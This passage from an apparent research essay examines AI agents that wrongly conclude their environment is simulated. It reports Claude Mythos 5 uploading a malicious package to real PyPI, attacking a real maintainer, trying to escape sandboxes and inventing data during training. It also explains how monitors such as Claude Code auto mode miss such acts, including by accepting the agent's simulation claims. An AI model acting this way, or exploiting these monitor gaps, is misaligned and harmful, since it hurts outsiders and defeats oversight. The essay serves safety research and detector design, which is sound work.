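- The project matches the theme of the exercise (21 percent). The model found it by searching for that theme.
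- The exercise must have a reliable solution, so its designers must control the maintainer (34 percent). This assumes that attacking the maintainer is the solution.

The instruction file is about as likely to appear with a real maintainer as with a simulated one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it provides almost no evidence either way. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than the other models in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

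All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the maintainer was human, and reviewers who know this will notice a bad argument for the wrong conclusion more readily than a bad argument for the right one. A fairer test would give the model the same weak clues in two cases, one with a real target and one with a simulated one. A separate version in which believing the target was simulated made the task harder would show whether convenience influenced the model's conclusion.

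### Errors that confirm themselves

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) offers a theory of how an agent can stay wrong while acting rationally on what it believes. The agent has a flawed model of the world, chooses the action that looks best under it, and learns from the results of that action. In the simplest case, based on a concept from economics called Berk–Nash equilibrium, an action a and a belief θ sustain each other if

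- a is the best action for an agent that believes θ, and
- θ fits the results of a at least as well as any other belief the agent can consider.

A common measure of how badly a belief fits is

D(θ) = Σₒ P(o | a) log [P(o | a) / Q_θ(o | a)].

P(o | a) is the true probability of observing o after action a, and Q_θ(o | a) is the probability according to the belief. D is zero when the belief predicts perfectly. The belief that the environment is a perfect replica of the internet has a D of zero, so an agent that considers only different kinds of simulation would settle on that belief and never find a reason to change it.

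The experiments can test the theory's assumptions, including that the agent either can't consider the truth or has no evidence for it. But Mythos 5 did consider the truth. At action 82 of the PyPI run, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, before deciding that it was probably in a simulation. One clear line in a tool result was also enough to make it change course.

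The second assumption is that the agent's action is the best one under its belief. In the GitHub replays, Mythos 5 attacked in situations where its copies said the attack would harm a real person. That action would be best only for an agent that gave little weight to such harm, and its goals would then be at fault as well as its beliefs.

The third is that the results of the action support the belief. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid arguments. They also had Claude Opus 5 judge only the tool calls and results. These were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for a link in one. So the model's stated belief moved against most of the evidence,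 which a self-confirming error doesn't explain.

The theory may apply better to training. Most practice environments are simulated, so a model that calls them simulated is right, and a reckless action there harms nobody. If the action also completes the task, the model earns a reward. Nothing in that experience would teach the model that the same reasoning is dangerous on the real internet.

### Possible causes in training

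Anthropic found that in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the environment was simulated. Most of these episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and in some of the tasks a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed passwords, invented data and, in one case, paid with a colleague's card, saying it was in "a sandbox anyway".

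Milder forms of biased reasoning were more common. A classifier flagged them in 3.4 percent of episodes early in Mythos 5's training and 2.0 percent late in training. In 42 percent of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check whether it had broken a rule, and in only 0.5 percent it claimed that a situation wasn't real.

Since these rates fell during training, Anthropic doubts that its environments directly reward biased reasoning. But the rates could also have fallen if some environments rewarded the habit and others discouraged it more strongly. The rates in training also don't closely match later behaviour. In one family of computer-use tasks, Opus 5 used the simulation excuse in about 0.21 percent of episodes late in training, compared with 0.14 percent for Mythos 5, yet Opus 5 behaved much better in tests.

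There is better evidence that Mythos 5 lacked training that could have reduced the problem. Anthropic had left out tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. It later took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with more alignment tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and the version with the added tasks scored 2.8. The released model and the version with added tasks came from the same checkpoint, so differences in earlier training can't explain the gap between them.

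Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that draw whichever conclusion helps them complete the task. They infer this from the model's behaviour, as they had no access to details of the training. Anthropic found no single root cause.

### Why newer models behave better

Claude models released after Mythos 5 have done better in simulated versions of these incidents. The first two columns of results come from tests by Anthropic, as does the score for biased reasoning. The last column comes from the 100 exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues described earlier:

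| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox | Average biased-reasoning score | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | about 4.6 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | about 4 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | about 1.7 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | about 1.6 | 0.3% |

Biased reasoning can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct, because Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse on it but did severe harm half as often. Mythos 5 may have been more capable of carrying out an attack, or more willing to act on a convenient conclusion. When Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 didn't complete an attack in the exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, they mostly cited practical obstacles, while the newer models mostly said it would be out of scope or harmful.

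The improvement is also less general than the comparison with Mythos 5 suggests. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the older Opus 4.6 did severe harm in 21 percent of runs, less often than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The auditor model in this test tries to provoke misconduct, so all three rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

Anthropic believes that broader alignment training and the removal of flawed practice tasks explain at least part of the improvement. A rival explanation is that newer models more often recognise the exercises as tests of alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 said it was an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers, and the newer Claude models gave that answer much more often.

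Beliefs about simulation also make Anthropic's results hard to interpret. In the hacking exercise, every run with severe harm included a claim that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. These claims were true in the tests, so the results can't show whether a model would make them as readily about the real internet.

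Replays of the original incidents avoid part of this problem, because the recorded tool results came from real systems. When Anthropic gave each model one turn at the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI upload, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, so its caution depended on the situation. A transcript full of another model's misconduct may also look like an alignment test. Suppressing the newer models' representations of evaluation awareness during replays would help separate the two explanations, as long as the steering didn't also change how they weigh harm.

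## Detecting a mismatch before the agent acts

When Anthropic reran the PyPI transcript, adding one clear line stating that the host was on the public internet kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. That line was missing from the real run because nobody was comparing the model's beliefs with the facts. A mismatch detector would make that comparison before every risky action.

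### The detection sequence

The natural place for a detector is the harness, which sees each finished command before running it. The detector then doesn't have to find the agent's commitment point, which researchers can locate only once the reasoning is complete. It works in six steps:

1. Spot a consequential action, such as a command that deletes data.
2. List the facts that have to be true for the action to make sense.
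3. Estimate what the agent believes about each fact, by asking copies of it or reading its activations.
4. Find out the truth from a source that doesn't depend on the agent.
5. Compare the two.
6. Let the action proceed, make a further check, ask a person, or stop.

In the earlier example, an agent told to remove old test data is about to delete every table in a database. The harness pauses the command, and the detector fills in this table:

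| Fact the deletion presupposes | Agent's probability | Independent source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live service uses the database | 97% | The server's connection list shows the company's web shop | False: stop |
| A backup from the past day exists | 90% | The newest backup is three months old | False: stop |
| The database's owner agreed | 85% | No record of approval | Unknown: ask the owner |
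| The user wants every table gone | 80% | The request mentions only "old test data" | Unknown: ask the user |

The first two rows are mismatches, and either is enough to stop the command. The detector can then pass its findings to the agent. If the agent was sincerely mistaken, it should drop the plan. If all four facts had been true, the command could have gone ahead.

The detector has to get the connection list from the server that the command would reach. If it looked up the database by name in the settings file that misled the agent, it would repeat the agent's mistake. It should also get the list immediately before the command runs, because a service could connect after an earlier check.

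### Where to find the truth

The state of files and tools is the easiest to look up. A program can list a folder's contents or count a database's connections in less than a second, but it has to check the right property. In the September 2026 accident with the directory junction, checking that each path began with the test folder's name would still have allowed the deletion of 48,000 files.

A program can check whether an action is permitted only if someone has recorded the permission, for instance in a list of approved targets. The deletion at PocketOS showed that a working password is not a record of permission.

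The people running a test know it is a test, but they may be wrong about what the agent can reach. In the PyPI incident, the prompt stated that there was no internet access. A detector that compared Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation with the organisers' description would have found no mismatch and allowed the upload. To detect the mismatch, it would have needed a measurement, such as trying to contact an outside server from inside the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation.

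Often, what the user wants isn't written down anywhere. The detector can search the request and earlier messages, but if the answer isn't there, it has to ask the user.

### Why read the belief at all?

A detector that can look up the truth doesn't seem to need the agent's belief. For example, an agent should be stopped from deleting a database that a web shop is using, whatever the agent believes.

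Requiring a reading of the agent's belief can make the detector worse. Suppose the detector spots 95 percent of consequential actions, lists the crucial fact for 80 percent of those, and correctly determines whether that fact is true in 95 percent of the cases where it lists it. If it stops the action whenever it finds the fact is false, it catches 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 72 percent of the mistakes. If it also requires a reading that shows the agent is mistaken, and the reading is right 90 percent of the time, it catches only about 65 percent. A detector should therefore never require a belief reading to stop an action.

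Reading an agent's beliefs from its activations can help a detector choose what to check, mainly by showing what the agent is assuming. If a description of the activations mentions a temporary backup just before the agent wipes a folder, the detector can check whether the folder really is a temporary backup. Quick lookups need little prioritizing, but a person can answer only so many questions. It is safer to rank those questions by how much harm the action could do than by how much doubt the agent expresses, because an overconfident agent expresses almost none, even about its most harmful mistakes.

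Belief readings might also help distinguish a mistake from a bad intention. *AgentDecept* (2026) uses probes to look for three kinds of deception in agents' reports: falsification, concealment and equivocation. An agent that sincerely reports a false belief should not trigger the probes. But *AgentDecept* cites warnings against treating a probe score as a direct measure of a model's beliefs. A simpler test is to give the agent the correct information and see whether it changes its plan.

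The most promising use of a natural language autoencoder is to reveal assumptions that the detector's designers didn't think to list. This could work in principle, but the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes contain invented details. It also can't reveal a fact that the agent hasn't considered. For example, if the agent has never considered whether a folder is a junction, its activations may contain nothing about junctions.

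For tool state and recorded permissions, looking up the actual values is better than relying on belief readings, which are at most a supplement. Belief readings are more useful when no lookup is possible, but that is also when their accuracy is hardest to check.

### Rare mistakes and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the mistakes it looks for are rare. Suppose agents take 100,000 risky actions, of which 100 rest on a false belief. The detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it catches 90 percent of these, and it raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others:

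| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Action rests on a false belief | 90 | 10 |
| Action doesn't rest on a false belief | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent.

Checking several facts per action raises the false alarm rate. If the detector compares four facts and each comparison has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 3.9 percent of sound actions will trigger at least one. That is more than 3,900 false alarms per 100,000 sound actions, and precision falls to about 2 percent.

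Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends five minutes on each, the 1,089 alarms take about 91 hours, or roughly an hour for every mistake caught. That is worth the time if the mistake would have destroyed a company's records, but a reviewer who sees 11 false alarms for every real one may start approving the flagged actions without checking them.

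False alarms do little harm if an alarm only triggers an automatic lookup. If the lookup classifies 99 percent of the alarms correctly, it keeps 89 of the 90 real ones and only 10 of the 999 false ones, which raises the precision to 90 percent. This works only if the lookup makes different errors from the detector. A second model that reads the same misleading transcript may well make the same errors.

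### How existing monitors work

No widely used product runs the whole sequence, but some run parts of it. The best documented is auto mode in Claude Code, in which a classifier allows or blocks each tool call. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it was turning auto mode on by default for most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

A check made before the agent acts has to catch mistakes such as wrong beliefs about tools and about what users want. Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour includes agents deleting branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and trying to change the structure of a production database. The company attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user didn't intend.

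BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes a two-stage classifier. A fast filter that leans towards blocking checks every tool call, and a slower model reasons about whether to block the calls it flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the tool call, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

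In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real requests and missed 17 percent of 52 overeager actions. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. If the classifier had the same error rates in the earlier example, it would catch 83 of the 100 mistakes and raise about 400 false alarms, for a precision of 17 percent. Its false-alarm rate would probably be higher there, since all 100,000 actions are risky and most of the real requests presumably were not.

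Auto mode did much worse in a stress test of ambiguous permissions, which put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81 percent) and stopped 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. A classifier that sees only the request and the command often can't tell which of two similar targets the user meant. It would need to get the facts from another source, which is the fourth step of the sequence.

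### Monitors on the 2026 transcripts

Anthropic tested what its monitors would have done during three of the incidents from its hacking exercises. Besides auto mode, it tried an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact. In that monitor, Claude Opus 4.8 flags suspicious actions and a second filter reviews the flags:

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
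|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, malicious package | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions with the model's reasoning visible, about 50% without it |
| Internal research model, neighbouring systems | 7% | Would have flagged the incident, but only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm |
| Opus 4.7, real company | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

A monitor can prevent harm without blocking every action, but its success depends partly on what the agent does after a block. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company when auto mode blocked it. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again, and auto mode blocked those too. After three blocked actions in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue, so Anthropic thinks the attack would have been unlikely to succeed unnoticed.

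The internal research model rarely resumed its attack after a block, but auto mode blocked so few of its actions that much of the attack might have gone through. Anthropic suspects that auto mode blocked so few because the attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block. Whether a command is a legitimate exercise or a crime can depend on who owns the target machine, so a monitor without that information can't tell which it is.

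Anthropic's hacking-misuse classifiers flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet. The classifiers respond to hacking in general and would have blocked the legitimate exercise too, so evaluators switch them off.

Anthropic has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. This supports checking the facts about the environment, because an open internet connection is a reason to stop whether or not the agent thinks the internet is simulated. But Anthropic built the classifier in response to these incidents, so catching them doesn't show how well it would catch other kinds of mistakes.

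### How a monitor inherits a false belief

The offline monitor's results for Mythos 5 show how an agent's mistaken belief can mislead the system overseeing it. The monitor judges whether an action is harmful, and publishing a malicious package in a simulation harms nobody. When the monitor read the agent's reasoning, it classified the activity as permitted because the agent repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. It flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, a rate that could easily be mistaken for ordinary false alarms.

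Repetition can make such a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a monitor starts with a 50 percent probability that the environment is simulated, and treats the agent as 1.5 times as likely to say so in a simulation as on the real internet. One such statement raises the probability to 60 percent. Ten raise it to 98 percent if the monitor counts them as independent. But if all ten rest on a single assumption by the agent, the monitor should count them as one and stay at 60 percent.

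A monitor may also share the agent's tendencies. Opus 4.8 is itself prone to biased reasoning, so it may have been quick to accept the same arguments. Using another developer's model as the monitor would reduce this risk but wouldn't help if the transcript were misleading.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a complete remedy, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack without seeing that reasoning. In that transcript, the monitor flagged none of the commands or their results, perhaps because they didn't show that anyone had been harmed.

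A developer could instead run the monitor twice on each action, with and without the reasoning. If the monitor flags the action only when the reasoning is hidden, some claim in the reasoning must be making the action look acceptable. For Mythos 5, that claim would have been "this is a simulation", and the detector could then have tested it. This would double the compute needed for monitoring, and nobody has reported trying it on these transcripts.

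### Tests with activations

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested all three steps together in a working agent: decoding its beliefs about its environment from its activations, comparing those beliefs with an independent record, and stopping actions that rest on a mismatch. Aghzal and colleagues write that interpretability research has no benchmarks for agents. Several studies have tested some of the steps.

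Okcu and colleagues decoded the agent's beliefs at every step and knew the true state of the game, so they had both things a detector needs to compare. But they used them to explain the agent's moves rather than to stop any. Aghzal and colleagues' web-agent probe is closer to real work, but it predicted errors without identifying a belief behind them.

Other probes are trained to detect wrong tool calls in general. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained linear probes on 18 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 750 requests that required a function call, and the probe used the activations at the last token of the finished call. The AUROC was above 0.80 in most models and layers, and averaged about 0.06 higher for the largest models than for those with about 8 billion parameters.

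The probes also detected kinds of error absent from their training data, often with an AUROC above 0.75, which matters because nobody can anticipate every mistake. But each test consisted of a single request and a single call, with no files or databases for the model to hold mistaken beliefs about. Most errors were things like a wrong value or a missing parameter.

Results from longer tasks are less encouraging. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They trained probes on ordinary runs to predict whether the next tool call would be wrong, then tested them on new tasks under ordinary conditions and under three kinds of attack, including malicious instructions hidden in the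 material the agent reads.

The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.73. The entropy of the tool call, a much simpler measure, did better in all 12 combinations of model and condition, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.82. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant in only one combination, in which the probe did worse than guessing.

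The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Yeats and colleagues read the activations after the model had written its call, and their probes worked best in the middle to late layers. Bhandari and Lingthep read them before the call, in the last layer only, and had just 1,027 training examples across the three models. The attacks can't fully explain the gap, because the probes also did worse than entropy in ordinary runs.

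Neither method can replace checking the agent's beliefs against the actual environment. Entropy measures uncertainty, so it may be low when an agent writes a delete command in the confident but mistaken belief that it has the test copy. An error probe can detect only information that is present in the model's activations. If nothing the agent has read distinguishes the live database from the test copy, its activations will be the same in both cases, and no probe could detect the mistake.

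A detector may be able to find out what an agent believes just by asking it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studies belief inertia, in which agents in simulated households keep an earlier belief after observing something that contradicts it. After an observation, the researchers asked the agent a yes-or-no question about an object and compared the answer with the agent's reasoning at the next step. The two matched 96 percent of the time when the reasoning implied "no" and 92 percent when it implied "yes". This suggests that a detector could estimate stated beliefs with little extra computation. It doesn't show that the answers match what the agent represents internally, because both the answers and the reasoning are text from the same model.

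### Simpler measures

Several simpler measures prevent the same accidents without a detector:

| Measure | Mistakes it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run, which shows a command's effects without carrying it out | Misjudged effects, redirected paths | Many tools don't offer one |
| Fresh read before each write | Outdated copies of files | Changes between the read and the write |
| Explicit scope | Wrong beliefs about permission | Situations the scope doesn't mention |
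| Reversible operations | Any mistake whose effects stay within the system | Leaked data, harm to outsiders |
| Exit option | Searching for a substitute when the task is impossible | Giving up too early |
| Belief summary for the agent | Losing track of what is known and unknown | Facts the summary doesn't cover |

A dry run can detect a mismatch before the real command runs. The agent first writes down what it expects the command to do, such as delete 200 files, all in the test folder. If the dry run lists 48,000 files in another project, the harness stops the command. This tests the agent's beliefs about both the command and the files, and it doesn't require access to activations. The dry run has to interpret the command exactly as the real run would. For example, listing the intended folder separately wouldn't have revealed the misplaced quotation marks that caused a command to wipe a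 Cursor user's C: drive.

A fresh read is most reliable when the storage system enforces it. Each file gets a version number, and a write has to include the number the agent last read. If someone has changed the file since then, the numbers differ and the system rejects the write.

Anthropic advises evaluators to define the agent's scope in every prompt by naming the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase limits as instructions, not claims. If someone has left the internet connection open by mistake, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the claim "You do not have internet access" is false, and an agent that believes it may conclude that any internet it finds must be simulated. Reminders of scope lose their effect after a few turns, so the harness should repeat them just before consequential actions. Anthropic also advises giving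 the scope to the monitor, which could have helped auto mode recognise that the research model's neighbours were off limits.

Reversible operations limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, whatever the agent believes about its environment. For example, a harness could move deleted files to a holding area for a few days, so the agent needs less certainty before deleting them. The holding area has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent may empty it too. A holding area can't reverse effects outside the system, such as strangers installing a malicious package the agent published.

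Letting an agent quit an impossible task removes one motive for convenient beliefs. The internal research model readily quit when it had that option. However, some agents may quit too readily. In 18.6 percent of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, the model made up an excuse to give up. Evaluators can also avoid assigning impossible tasks by confirming that each task has a solution, as Anthropic now recommends.

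A belief summary tries to correct the agent's picture of its environment before it chooses an action. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* tested this with the object-tracking household program described earlier. To find out whether the program's probabilities mattered, the researchers also tried a version that remembered only what the agent had already seen. The table shows the share of tasks completed by agents that alternate between reasoning and acting:

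| Model | No help | Memory only | Memory and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1% | 76.1% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | Not reported | 94.0% |

The probabilities helped both smaller models beyond what memory did, and for Qwen they account for the whole gain. Part of this improvement comes from knowledge the agents lacked. The program starts with the game's rules about where each object can be, and nobody could give an agent such rules for a company's servers. In one task, Sonnet ran out of steps looking for an egg, partly in places where the game never puts eggs. With the program's list, it found the egg in the rubbish bin.

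The benefit was small for Sonnet, which already completed most tasks. In a second game, which involved simple science experiments, the program combined with a check for invalid actions raised Llama's average score from 53 to 66 out of 100 and Qwen's from 71 to 81, while Sonnet's stayed at about 92. Strong models may be able to keep track of a small household without the program. It is unknown whether the program would help them more in an environment too large for them to track.

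Training can also teach an agent to maintain such a summary itself. *ReBel* has agents write out their beliefs in a structured form, which the training process can check against their observations. The trained agents completed 93.2 percent of tasks in the same household game, 20.4 percentage points more than agents trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The check works because later observations in the game reveal where the objects are. But when an agent deletes the wrong database, the observation that reveals its mistake comes after the data is gone.
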